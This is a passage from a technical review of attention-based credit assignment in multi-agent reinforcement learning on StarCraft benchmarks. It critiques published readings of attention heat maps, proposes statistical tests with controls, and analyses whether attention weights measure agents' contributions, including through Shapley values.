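*AIIR-MIX* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses attention to compute an extra reward for each agent, which its mixing network combines with the team reward. A shared network turns each agent's state and last action into a vector, and the attention score between two agents is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Li and colleagues plotted the weights from one battle and found that each Zealot always gave more weight to the other two Zealots. They matched two peaks in the weights, at time steps 5 and 23, to screenshots of units cooperating.

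This score makes the result almost inevitable. Unit type is part of the state information, so two Zealots tend to have similar inputs and therefore similar lists, perhaps even before training. If the similarity is 0.9 between Zealots and 0.3 between a Zealot and a Stalker, the softmax gives a fellow Zealot 1.8 times the weight of a Stalker. So the pattern could arise even if the network has learned nothing about cooperation.

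*ContriQ* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses attention in two places. The first is each agent's own network, where the agent weights the allies it can see. In the battle the paper plots, both Stalkers and Zealots gave more weight to Zealots. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as Stalkers learning to protect the Zealots, and Zealots learning to stick together to focus fire. Both observations fit a single pattern in which every agent attends more to Zealots, and the two motives are the researchers' interpretation. The paper's position plots also show that the three Zealots stayed close to one another throughout, so the Zealots' weights could reflect distance rather than unit type.

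The second place is the mixer, which has two levels. At the first level there is one head for each enemy j, and the head's weights λ_i,j over the allies represent how much each ally contributes to attacking that enemy. At the second level, a weight γ_j represents the priority of each enemy:

Q_tot = Σ_j γ_j Σ_i λ_i,j Q_i

The total weight of agent i is therefore Σ_j γ_j λ_i,j. Both sets of weights come from a softmax, so the total weights sum to 1 over the team.

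The main observation about the priority weights is that an enemy's weight rises in the last few time steps before it dies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the team has learned to focus fire on the most vulnerable enemy. But the mixer computes γ_j partly from the sum of the agents' actions, which includes how many agents are attacking each enemy. Several agents are often attacking an enemy that is about to die, so its weight could rise because of the number of attackers rather than its low health.

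They introduce their findings on the contribution weights in the same words as Yang and colleagues, referring to "the correlation of attention weights and agent features", and again give no coefficient. At first the two Stalkers have the larger weights for enemies 0 and 4, and later the Zealots do. Ally 0's weights fade before it dies at time step 30 and reach the bottom of the colour scale afterwards. From this, they too conclude that the mixer could encourage survival.

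Health may not explain the low weights after death, because an ally's input here includes its action, and a dead unit has only one available action. The fading before death is better evidence that health affects the weights, since ally 0 could still act. But this is one unit in one battle, and its position and choice of actions may have changed at the same time. The paper's map table also reverses the unit counts for 2s3z, listing two Zealots and three Stalkers, so its agent labels need the same check as Qatten's.

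### The same formula in later mixers

Later papers kept Qatten's way of combining agent values but changed what goes into the keys. *Boosting Value Decomposition via Unit-Wise Attentive State Representation* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced UNSR, whose mixer has four heads, each with a softmax over agents, and combines them using non-negative weights. Each key comes from a learned summary of the agent's observations and history. The entries in this summary have no names, like the memory values in GraphMIX.

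The UNSR paper plots no attention weights. It compares the mixer with versions that replace the summary with the raw observation, the agent's memory, or a summary computed without memory. All three versions did worse than the original on the three maps tested. The choice of key therefore affects how well the team learns, but win rates don't show what any head tracks. UNSR won nearly all its battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where it trained for up to 5 million steps. Its network would be a better place than Qatten's to look for a cooldown head, although the reader would first have to find out how its summaries encode cooldown.

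Qatten's formula was still in use in late 2025. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents CD3T, which divides a battle into subtasks and assigns each agent to one of them every five time steps. CD3T has one mixer for choosing subtasks and another for choosing actions. Both use the version of the formula with head weights and have eight heads instead of four. The paper's appendix repeats Qatten's theorem and proof.

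In the mixer for choosing subtasks, the keys come from representations of the subtasks. As Zhu and colleagues write the formula, two agents on the same subtask have the same key and so the same weight, even if one is at full health and the other is nearly dead. Health can therefore affect the weights only through the state. Their settings use three subtasks, so a head can give at most three different weights at a time.

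Zhu and colleagues describe the credit assignment as interpretable. Their figures show the subtasks, the action representations and the course of a battle, but not the weights λ_i,h or w_h. In their experiments, replacing the attention mixer with QMIX lowered win rates, which is evidence that the mixer is useful but not that it is interpretable.

*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) applies the formula outside video games, to teams of language-model agents, with keys that describe which agents send messages to which. It calls the total weight k_i the "effective mixing coefficient".

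No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to quantify how closely a mixer's attention weights follow health, cooldown or type. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows one "exemplary" attention map, from a critic rather than a mixer, beside the allies' coordinates. It says the map reflects meaningful correlations between agents but gives no coefficient. The nearest recent work is *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which agents compute values from a small set of learned concepts. Training requires those concepts to reconstruct the agent's observation, so a reader can trace a concept back to named features. But the attention is over concepts inside each agent's network, and the mixer is an ordinary one such as VDN or QMIX.

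| Work | Attention over | Feature named | Episodes plotted | Statistic on weights | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatten, Yang and colleagues | agents, in the mixer | health, cooldown, type | one on each of two maps | none | none |
| ContriQ, Zhao and colleagues | allies and enemies, in the mixer; visible allies, in each agent | type, health, position | one | none | none |
| AIIR-MIX, Li and colleagues | pairs of agents, in the reward network | type | one | none | none |
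| UNSR, Zhao and colleagues | agents, in the mixer | none | none | none | none |
| CD3T, Zhu and colleagues | agents, in the mixers | none | none | none | none |
| *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | other agents, in the critic | none | curves over training | entropy | equal weights |

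## Measuring whether a head follows a feature, and ruling out false matches

The published readings depend on colours in a few heat maps, but anyone with a trained mixer can replace the colours with a number. The computing is cheap. Most of the effort goes into excluding ordinary causes, such as units dying, that also make weights and features move together. A careful measurement has these steps:

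1. Play several hundred test battles with each trained team, using at least five seeds. At every time step, save the full state, each unit's features exactly as the mixer receives them, and which units are alive.
2. Run the mixer on the saved states to get the attention weights λ_i,h. The agents play without the mixer, so this can happen afterwards.
3. Leave out dead units, and compare each living unit only with others at the same time step.
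4. Use a rank correlation for health, shield, cooldown and position, and a difference between groups for type.
5. Find the margin of error by resampling whole battles.
6. Tighten the threshold for significance to allow for the number of head and feature pairs.
7. Repeat the calculation with untrained mixers on the same saved states.

### Comparing units at the same time step

A head's weights add up to 1 at every time step, so a weight is high or low only relative to the others at that step. A weight of 0.3 is more than twice the average among eight living units but well below the average among two.

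Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line. Softmax weights are exponentials of the scores, so weight plotted against health is a curve even when a head scores units by health alone. A rank correlation avoids this problem by using only the order of the units. One such measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, is computed from every pair of living units at the same time step that differ in both health and weight. A pair agrees if the healthier unit has the higher weight. Gamma is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of these pairs, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

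Suppose five Marines have healths of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and a head gives them weights of 0.10, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30. Two Marines tie on health, which leaves nine of the ten pairs to compare. The healthier Marine has the larger weight in two pairs and the smaller weight in seven, so gamma is (2 − 7)/9, or about −0.56.

A single time step is weak evidence, because a random order of five units matches their health order perfectly 1 time in 120, and when only two units are left, gamma can only be 1 or −1. Counting pairs over all time steps and battles before dividing solves this. The opening moments then drop out of the health calculation, because every unit has full health and no pair differs. Whether the mixer masks dead units doesn't affect gamma, because the order of the living units' weights is the same either way.

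Unit type has no order, so it needs a different statistic. This statistic is the average log weight of the living Stalkers minus the average log weight of the living Zealots, computed at each time step and then averaged over time steps. Using logarithms makes it depend only on the ratios of weights. If a head scores units only by type, with a coefficient of 3 on being a Stalker, the statistic is 3, which means each Stalker gets about 20 times the weight of each Zealot.

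Gamma ignores how much the weights differ. A pair with weights of 0.201 and 0.199 counts as much as a pair with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so gamma should be reported with the average difference in log weight between the healthier and the less healthy unit of a pair.

### How much evidence the battles contain

Neighbouring time steps are nearly identical, so treating every row of the log as a separate observation exaggerates the evidence. A unit that is badly hurt at step 20 is still badly hurt at step 21, and its weight will hardly have changed. With 200 battles of 30 time steps and five units, the log has 30,000 rows. If the rows were independent, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.02 less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). With 200 independent observations, one for each battle, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

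Resampling whole battles gives a margin of error for gamma that allows for the similarity between time steps in the same battle. Each resample consists of 200 battles drawn at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and gamma is recalculated from all their time steps. The middle 95% of the values from 10,000 resamples gives the margin of error.

Testing more pairs of heads and features also makes a false match more likely. If position counts as one feature, measured for instance as distance to the nearest enemy, four heads and five features make 20 pairs on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. There are 12 on 5m_vs_6m, which has no shields or unit types. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers it to 0.25%, so the range to report is the middle 99.75% of the resampled results. This requires many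 draws, because even 10,000 leave only about a dozen results beyond each end of the range.

A reader who notices a cooldown pattern in one battle should also measure it in others. The simplest way is to search for matches in half the battles and calculate the reported figure from the other half.

All of this describes a single network. Head numbers do not correspond between training runs, so the test across seeds is whether each network has some head that follows cooldown. Picking the best of four heads inflates the result, so the baseline is the best of four heads in untrained mixers. If the best head in every one of five trained networks has a higher gamma than the best head in any of five untrained ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 252. With three of each it is 1 in 20, which is too weak for testing five features.

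### The nearest precedent: credit and distance to the prey

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; not the QPLEX group) measured a similar link, but for credit instead of attention weights. It introduced SQDDPG, a training method that estimates a separate credit value for each agent, based on what the agent adds to groups of its teammates. SQDDPG trains these values to sum to the team's value.

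In the task they analysed, three predators chase a prey that moves at random. The team's reward at each step is minus the distance between the prey and the nearest predator, with 10 points added for a catch, which ends the game. The researchers plotted the credits over one chase and saw that predators closer to the prey received more. They then checked the pattern on 1,000 random samples, using the Pearson correlation between a predator's credit and 1 divided by its distance to the prey. They did the same for the values from four other training methods.

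| Method | Correlation | Share of variance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQDDPG | 0.321 | 10.3% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| COMA | 0.127 | 1.6% | 0.0005 |
| IA2C | 0.051 | 0.3% | 0.16 |
| MADDPG | 0.009 | under 0.1% | 0.80 |
| IDDPG | 0.006 | under 0.1% | 0.87 |

The paper quantified an impression from one plot and compared the result with those from other methods. However, the correlation of 0.321 is modest. Its square is about 0.10, so inverse distance accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance in credit. Predicting a predator's credit from its inverse distance would reduce the typical error by only 5%.

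The tiny p-value is compatible with this because it measures how hard the data are to reconcile with no correlation at all, and it shrinks as the sample grows. COMA's correlation also passes the usual threshold, and it accounts for less than 2% of the variance. (The p-values in the table fit a sample of about 750 pairs, which could be 250 moments with three predators each, and not 1,000.)

Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on agents that control voltage in power networks. The test used 480 samples to compare each agent's credit with a combination of the active and reactive power that its solar panels supply. The thesis omits the p-values from its table and reports only that they are all within 5%. With 480 independent samples, a correlation of 0.09 would pass that threshold while accounting for less than 1% of the variance.

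The predator test also combined samples from different moments. Towards the end of a chase, the predators are close to the prey and a catch is near, so all three credits could rise together even if the method never distinguished between the predators. MADDPG's result is some evidence against this explanation. Each of its value networks estimates the whole team's return, which should also rise as the catch approaches, yet MADDPG's correlation is close to zero. Comparing the three predators at the same moment would show whether the method distinguishes between them.

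Inverse distance also allows a few samples taken very near the prey to dominate a Pearson correlation, because it rises by 0.5 when the distance falls from 2 to 1 but by 9 when the distance falls from 1 to 0.1. A rank correlation would not have this weakness.

SQDDPG's credit corresponds to the whole term k_i Q_i in Qatten, not to the attention weight. That term can rise when the agent's value rises, even if every weight stays the same. The correlation of 0.321 therefore does not indicate how closely we should expect attention weights to follow a feature.

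### Fewer survivors, larger weights

Pooling time steps is much more dangerous for attention weights, because a masked softmax divides the same total among fewer units as units die. Suppose a head ignores all features and always gives the living units equal weights. Early in a battle, eight units with a health of 1.0 each get a weight of 0.125. Later, two survivors with a health of 0.3 each get 0.5. Across these ten rows, the correlation between weight and health is exactly −1, and a reader would conclude that the head attends to wounded units.

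The same head could also appear to follow cooldown. At the first time step, all eight units are alive, none has fired, and the weights are at their lowest. Later, some units have a high cooldown and the survivors' weights are larger. The pooled correlation between cooldown and weight would then be positive, the direction that Yang and colleagues reported for head 1 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

Comparing units within a time step exposes this false match. The eight early weights are all equal, and so are the two later ones, so there are no untied pairs for gamma to count. Multiplying each weight by the number of living units has a similar effect in a scatter plot, because both 0.125 × 8 and 0.5 × 2 equal 1.

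Without masking, a head with uniform attention would give each of the eight units a weight of 0.125 throughout, including the dead ones, so this false match would not occur. *SMACv2* lists QPLEX settings that include an option to mask dead units, but the option is off.

### Type, shield and health move together

Comparing units within a time step does not help when two features change together. On Protoss maps such as 3s5z_vs_3s6z, shields fall before health, so a unit usually has either full health and some shield, or reduced health and no shield.

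This is enough to produce a perfect false match. Suppose a head scores units by shield alone, with a positive coefficient, and no shields have grown back. Take two units that differ in health:

- If one has full health and the other does not, the second has no shield. The healthier unit has at least as much shield, so its weight is higher or equal.
- If both have lost health, neither has any shield, and their weights are equal.

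No pair is discordant, so gamma for health is 1, although the health coefficient is zero. We can separate the two features by comparing units that have both lost their shields, which can differ only in health, and units that both have full health, which can differ only in shield. Shields can grow back, so a unit that has retreated with low health and regained its shield is especially informative.

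Unit type is related to both health and shield. Rashid and colleagues give Stalkers 80 shield points and Zealots 50. If one unit of each type takes 60 points of damage, the Zealot loses its whole shield and 10 points of health, while the Stalker keeps a quarter of its shield and all of its health. A head that favours healthy units would then favour the Stalker even if it ignored type, and a head that favours Stalkers would seem to favour healthy units even if it ignored health.

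Feature scaling can hide how tough a unit is. In *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight environment modelled on SMAC, each unit's health is expressed as a fraction of its maximum. Two undamaged units of different types therefore both have a health value of 1.0, even if one can survive more damage than the other.

Counting only pairs of the same type tests whether type explains a match with health. With all three Stalkers and five Zealots alive, 13 of the 28 pairs qualify. If gamma stays about the same, type does not explain the match. If gamma falls to near zero, the head was probably separating Stalkers from Zealots. A reader with the trained network can also compare these results with the feature coefficients, which separate the features exactly within each state.

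A unit's ID number is also a proxy for its type. Rashid and colleagues note that the state lists units in a fixed order by ID. On a fixed map, agent 6 is the same type of unit in every battle. If agent 6 is a Zealot, a head that attends to it could be following Zealots in general or whatever usually happens to that particular Zealot.

### The cooldown column can contain energy

Samvelyan and colleagues store two quantities in one column. For most allied units the column holds the cooldown, but for a Medivac it holds energy, which the unit spends on healing. On a map such as MMM2, a head with a positive coefficient on this column would favour units that have just fired and Medivacs with plenty of energy left. At the start of a battle every other unit has a cooldown of zero, so the head would favour the Medivac, even though it cannot attack.

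Inconsistent descriptions of the state also make features easy to mislabel. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists "energy" among the features of every ally and does not mention cooldown. Someone who labelled a heat map from that list would describe a Marine that had just fired as having high energy. *SMAClite*, by contrast, lists cooldown for every ally, directly after health.

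The remedy is to leave healers out of the cooldown calculation and see whether gamma changes. The data can also confirm which column holds cooldown, because on a map without healers that column is zero for every unit at the first time step and jumps when a unit attacks. Neither of the maps that Yang and colleagues plotted has a Medivac, so healers do not affect their reading of head 1.

### Untrained heads follow features too

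Before training, the key matrix K_h is random, but the keys are still linear functions of position, health, cooldown, shield and type. An untrained head therefore already has a coefficient for every feature, and its attention weights depend on all of them.

Rank correlations exaggerate the effect because they ignore how much the weights differ. Suppose five Marines stand close together with equal cooldowns and differ only in health. An untrained head with a health coefficient of 0.05 ranks them in exact order of health, so gamma is 1, and a coefficient of −0.05 reverses the order, so gamma is −1. In both cases the largest possible ratio between two weights is about 1.05, so the weights are almost uniform. A trained head with a coefficient of 2 also has a gamma of 1, but it can give an undamaged Marine seven times the weight of a nearly dead one. This is the main reason to report the size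 of the differences as well as gamma.

The direction of the effect can distinguish training from chance, but only if it is interpreted carefully. Suppose the sign of each untrained head's cooldown coefficient is like a coin toss. Then the probability that at least one of a mixer's four heads favours units with a high cooldown is 15/16, and the probability that all five mixers in a set have such a head is (15/16)⁵, or 72%. The finding "every seed had a head that favours units that have just fired" would therefore be true of most sets of five untrained mixers.

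A few hundred untrained mixers are easy to create. They should run on the states saved from the trained team's battles, because untrained agents would fight differently, and the comparison would then mix differences between the heads with differences between the battles. For each feature, the largest gamma and the largest difference in log weight among each untrained mixer's four heads give the range to expect without training. A trained head that falls inside this range gives no evidence that training assigned it the feature.

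### Fixed maps make battles predictable

On SMAC's fixed maps, the same units start in the same places every time. If the battles also unfold similarly, the time step alone predicts much of what happens to each unit, and a head that responds to the phase of the battle will match every feature that changes at predictable times.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues measured how predictable the team value is. For each of nine SMAC maps, they recorded three trained QMIX teams, each playing 8,192 battles for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then trained new networks of the same design to reproduce the original team values with some inputs set to zero. With all features hidden, a network could still use the time step.

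The next table shows the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the mean team value for the two maps that Yang and colleagues analysed.

| Hidden inputs | 5m_vs_6m | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 4.1% |
| Allies' health | 14% | 4.8% |
| Allies' shields | 14% | 4.3% |
| Enemies' health | 16% | 5.1% |
| Allies' health, shields, positions and last actions | 16% | 7.6% |
| Everything | 21% | 8.7% |

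With everything hidden, the error was below 10% of the mean value on seven of the nine maps, but reached 21% on 5m_vs_6m and 12% on 6h_vs_8z. Hiding the allies' health made no measurable difference on 5m_vs_6m and raised the error by 0.7% of the mean value on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

These figures do not show that the original teams ignored health. When Ellis and colleagues hid the allies' health, each agent could still see its own, and the last actions remained visible. A network can also use a feature even when other features could replace it. The percentages are relative to the mean team value, not to its variation, so they do not measure how much of the variation the time step explains. No condition hid only cooldown, and the experiment studied QMIX's team values, not attention weights.

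It does show that much of the information in the features is redundant on these maps. So a match between weights and health is weak evidence that the head responds to health, because the time step and the unit's number may predict both.

The second experiment in *SMACv2* trained agents that could not observe any units. They received only the time step, their own ID number and the list of actions available to them. That list reveals a little about enemies, since an agent can attack only those within range. The mixer or value network still had the full state during training. With MAPPO, which has no mixer, these agents did as well as agents with normal observations on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. With QMIX, they also did well on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and 8m_vs_9m, although normal agents were much better on the last two.

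Agents without observations failed to learn a good policy on only four maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 5m_vs_6m, corridor and 6h_vs_8z. Both maps in Qatten's attention analysis are among these four, which counts in its favour because battles there vary enough that agents have to react to what they see. Still, the time step predicts the team value on 3s5z_vs_3s6z fairly well, so the interpretation of head 1 needs to be checked for an effect of timing.

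The readings of 2s3z by Li and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues have weaker support, because a team can win on that map just as often by following a schedule. Peaks in the weights at particular time steps may therefore be part of the schedule. The same applies to the Banelings on bane_vs_bane.

A simple test for timing pairs the weights of each unit in one battle with the features of the same unit at the same time step in another battle, using only units alive in both. If gamma for cooldown is 0.6 with the correct features and 0.5 with the mismatched ones, most of the match comes from what the battles have in common, since the weights in one battle cannot respond to cooldowns in another. A mismatched gamma close to zero would mean that the weights follow what happened in their own battle.

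### What randomised teams change

The SMACv2 benchmark draws new teams for every battle. Each unit on a Protoss team has a 45% chance of being a Stalker, a 45% chance of being a Zealot, and a 10% chance of being a Colossus. Starting positions are also random. In some battles the allies start on one side and the enemies mirror them on the other, and in others the enemies surround the allies along four diagonals. Sight and attack ranges now depend on unit type.

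The randomisation makes the time step much less useful. Hiding everything raised the error in predicting the team value by 12% of its mean for five-unit Protoss teams, 15% for Terran and 18% for Zerg, compared with at most 7% on the original maps. Agents without observations could not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map tested.

The greatest benefit for attention maps is that a unit's type and starting position no longer depend on its number. Agent 3 may be a Stalker in one battle and a Zealot in the next. If a head's weight on agent 3 is consistently higher when that agent is a Stalker, the cause cannot be something specific to agent 3. About 90% of five-unit Protoss teams contain at least one Stalker and one Zealot, so most battles allow a direct comparison of the two types.

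Shield and health stay linked even when teams are random, because units still lose their shields before their health. For Protoss teams, hiding the allies' health raised the error by 0.4% of the mean team value and hiding their shields raised it by 0.2%, but hiding both raised it by 1.4%, probably because each feature can partly replace the other. On the fixed map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, hiding both was no worse than hiding health alone, perhaps because the time step supplied much of the same information.

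Enemy health was the most informative single feature on both the old and the new maps. Qatten's keys describe only allied units, so enemy health can affect the weights only through the query.

The shared-column problem recurs with Terran teams. Each unit has a 10% chance of being a Medivac, so about 41% of five-unit teams include at least one, and the cooldown calculation has to exclude Medivacs.

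## Does a larger weight mean a larger contribution?

Even if the measurements confirm that a head gives the most weight to units that have just fired, those units may not contribute the most to the team's result. The literature calls the weights credit, which encourages readers to equate weight with contribution. *NA²Q* (2023), for example, writes the team value as a combination of transformed agent values, each multiplied by "a credit that expresses the contribution" of that value. Qatten's formula, Q_tot = c(s) + Σ_i k_i Q_i, is simple enough that we can use algebra to check whether a larger weight means a larger contribution.

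### Different heads with the same team value

The formula contains the total weights k_i but not the attention weights of the separate heads. Suppose that in some state two heads give three agents the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The total weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Two heads that both give (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) have the same totals. With agent values of 4, 2 and 1, the first pair of heads outputs 3.1 and 1.9, the second pair outputs 2.5 and 2.5, and both pairs add 5 to the team value. Yet the first pair seems to have one head for agent 1 and another for agent 3, while the second pair shows no specialisation.

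Many such swaps are possible within a single state. With four heads and five agents, 16 weights can vary independently, because each head's weights must sum to 1. Fixing each agent's total weight across the heads still leaves 12 free.

However, the same network has to produce the weights in every state, which makes swaps harder. For a single attention layer that outputs one number, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proves that the outputs determine the heads up to their order, as long as no two heads score the inputs identically and every head affects the output. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that different parameters can give exactly the same function when heads have identical scores.

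*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar theorem for attention layers with full outputs. Outside special cases, two layers that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their heads and in linear changes inside each head. One such change multiplies all the keys by a matrix and undoes this in the query. In Qatten, that would change all 32 numbers in a key but leave the feature coefficients β_h the same, which is a reason to interpret the coefficients rather than the raw keys.

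Part of Kim and Kim's proof carries over to Qatten if the query stays fixed. Take three agents, two of them with identical features, and let Δ be the difference between the first agent's features and theirs. Head h gives the first agent a weight of

exp(β_h · Δ) / (2 + exp(β_h · Δ))

Kim and Kim prove that curves of this form with different coefficients cannot cancel or reproduce one another. In principle, someone who measured the total weight k_1 at enough values of Δ could therefore recover every head's coefficients. Two agents would not be enough, because two heads with cooldown coefficients of 1 and −1 would always give each agent a total weight of exactly 1, as would two heads that ignored cooldown.

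In real battles the query changes, because it depends on the state, which includes the unit features. On 5m_vs_6m, the four heads have 16 feature coefficients in each state, and matching the total weights of five agents imposes only 4 conditions. A flexible enough query network could therefore produce different heads with the same total weights in every state. Qatten's query network has only 64 units in its first layer, which limits this freedom by an unknown amount.

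Limited precision is another obstacle to recovering the heads. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, Kim and Kim's procedure recovered every head in every run. When they rounded the outputs to ordinary double precision, about 16 digits, using inputs of three numbers each, the procedure still recovered two heads in 99 of 100 runs but four heads in only 1 of 100. A better procedure might recover more heads at the same precision, but training a mixer leaves errors in Q_tot far larger than rounding errors.

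In an example with five Marines, two mixers with different heads can have very similar totals. The first mixer has two heads, one with a health coefficient of 0.4 and the other with a cooldown coefficient of 0.4. The second has two identical heads, each with a coefficient of 0.2 on both features.

| Marine | Health | Cooldown | Health head | Cooldown head | Total | Each mixed head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
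| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.161 | 0.383 | 0.190 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.222 | 0.240 | 0.463 | 0.233 | 0.465 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.161 | 0.343 | 0.172 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.205 | 0.197 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.168 | 0.240 | 0.408 | 0.202 | 0.405 |

Each Marine's total weight differs by at most 0.004 between the two mixers. When the scores differ little between units, the softmax is almost linear, and the total weights depend almost entirely on the sum of the heads' coefficients. Training then does little to favor a health head and a cooldown head over two mixed heads. Larger score differences make the two arrangements easier to tell apart.

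Whether a cooldown head appears in every seed is therefore a question for measurement, and the total weights are worth comparing at the same time. If the totals agree across seeds and the heads do not, the division of labour between heads is an accident of training. (Researchers on language models have searched deliberately for different attention weights that give the same output.)

### Weight times value

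Agent i contributes k_i Q_i to the team value, so its contribution depends on both its weight and its own value. In the earlier example with two heads and no head weights, the three agents have total weights of 0.62, 0.76 and 0.62 and values of 4, 2 and 1. Agent 2 has the largest weight but contributes only 1.52, while agent 1 contributes 2.48. Agent 3 has the same weight as agent 1 but contributes a quarter as much, 0.62. If an agent's value is negative, a larger weight makes its contribution more negative.

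The term k_i Q_i is still not a reliable measure of contribution, because agent values have no fixed zero, just as in VDN's plain sum. Adding 3 to all of agent 3's values raises its term from 0.62 to 2.48, the same as agent 1's, and lowering c(s) by 1.86 keeps the team value unchanged. The network for c(s) can learn this adjustment because the weights depend only on the state.

The scale is also not fixed in the version with head weights, because doubling every agent value and halving every head weight leaves each term unchanged. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) reports a trade-off of this kind in QMIX, trained on a task in which three predators chase a faster prey. The slopes ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, which correspond to Qatten's total weights, grew rapidly during training, and the estimated team value grew without bound. A penalty on large slopes held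 them down early in training, but the agent values grew larger instead. Another correction slowed the growth of the agent values, but the slopes kept rising.

That was a training failure, so a normal run may be steadier. Even so, a larger total weight in one seed than in another may only mean that the first network uses smaller agent values. The change in team value when agent i switches from action a′ to action a, k_i (Q_i(a) − Q_i(a′)), avoids both problems. Adding a constant to the agent's values doesn't change this difference, and neither does doubling the values while halving the weights.

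### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a team's payoff. Agents join the team one at a time, and each agent's marginal contribution is the change in payoff when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders of joining.

To apply this to Qatten, fix the state and give each agent that has not joined a baseline value b_i, such as the value of its "stop" action. When agent i joins, its value changes from b_i to Q_i. The state has not changed, so c(s) and all the weights stay the same, and the team value changes by k_i (Q_i − b_i). This is true whichever agents joined earlier. Every order gives the same number, so the average is also

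φ_i = k_i (Q_i − b_i)

Computing an exact Shapley value usually requires going through every possible subset of the team, but here it takes one multiplication. The reader still has to supply the baseline. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes explicit credit methods from implicit ones such as value decomposition, which "do not purposely assess the individual actions against a certain baseline".

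The choice of baseline and the treatment of absent agents can each reverse the ranking of the agents. The next table adds stopping values of 3.5, 0 and 0.5 to the example. Its last column uses a different game, in which the mixer leaves absent agents out of the softmax.

| Agent | Total weight | Agent value | φ_i, baseline 0 | φ_i, baseline "stop" | Shapley value, absent agents masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
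| 1 | 0.62 | 4 | 2.48 | 0.31 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 2 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | −0.43 |

Agent 1 contributes the most if the baseline is 0. If the baseline is the value of stopping, agent 2 contributes the most, because agent 1 would have lost only 0.5 of its value by stopping. Under masking, agent 3 gets a negative credit even though its weight and value are both positive. This is because each head then averages only over the agents that remain, and including an agent with a low value usually lowers the average.

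These results may seem to conflict with *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), which argues that attention weights cannot be Shapley values if a model attends to some inputs more than others. Its proof defines the payoff as the total amount of attention. When an input is absent, the attention it would have received goes to the others.

A single Qatten head shows why those assumptions give agents equal credit. Its weights sum to 1 for any team with at least one agent, so the first agent to join adds 1 and later ones add nothing. With three agents, each joins first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, whatever the attention weights are.

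The formula φ_i = k_i (Q_i − b_i) rests on different assumptions. The payoff is the team value, an absent agent keeps its weight but contributes its baseline value, and the credit depends on both the agent's value and its weight. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state their result as ruling out every possible game, which is too strong. If an absent agent's weight were simply removed, a team's payoff could be the sum of its members' weights, and the weights would be Shapley values by construction. But that game would be uninformative about the battle because it ignores the agent values.

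They also argue that leave-one-out scores, which measure the loss when one member leaves the full team, cannot be Shapley values outside a degenerate case. This claim is false for additive games such as Qatten's. Replacing agent 2's value with the baseline lowers the team's value by k_2 (Q_2 − b_2), which is exactly agent 2's Shapley value. In their proof, they separate the orders in which an agent joins last from the rest and note that the rest also contribute to the Shapley value. With three agents, agent 2 joins last in a third of the orders. Those orders contribute 1.52/3 to its average and the others contribute 2 × 1.52/3, which add up to its leave-one-out score of 1.52.

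Shapley values can exactly divide a total that is itself wrong, as they would on the payoff table of Wang and colleagues, where Qatten ranked the best joint action last. Holding the state fixed also leaves out what would have happened if an agent had been missing from the battle. A team without its Medivac would soon have been in a different state, with different weights and values.

### Weights do not choose actions

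In the earlier example, the head weights changed the total weights from 0.62, 0.76 and 0.62 to 1.33, 0.84 and 1.33. This change leaves the best joint action the same because the total weights are positive and do not depend on the actions. The mixer also does not run during battles. A high weight from head 1 therefore cannot directly explain why the Stalker retreated.

The mixer sees the full state and the agents do not, so a team value that uses the state could favour a joint action that is best only for agents who know the state. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that using the state in QMIX and QPLEX does not bias the choice of action in this way. They could not extend the proof to a variant of QMIX that gives better joint actions more importance in the loss.

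In Qatten, each Q_i depends only on agent i's history and action, so it stays the same in all the states that fit the agents' histories. Averaging Q_tot over those states gives a constant plus Σ_i k̄_i Q_i, where k̄_i is the average total weight of agent i. Every k̄_i is positive, so each agent's own best action is still part of the best joint action.

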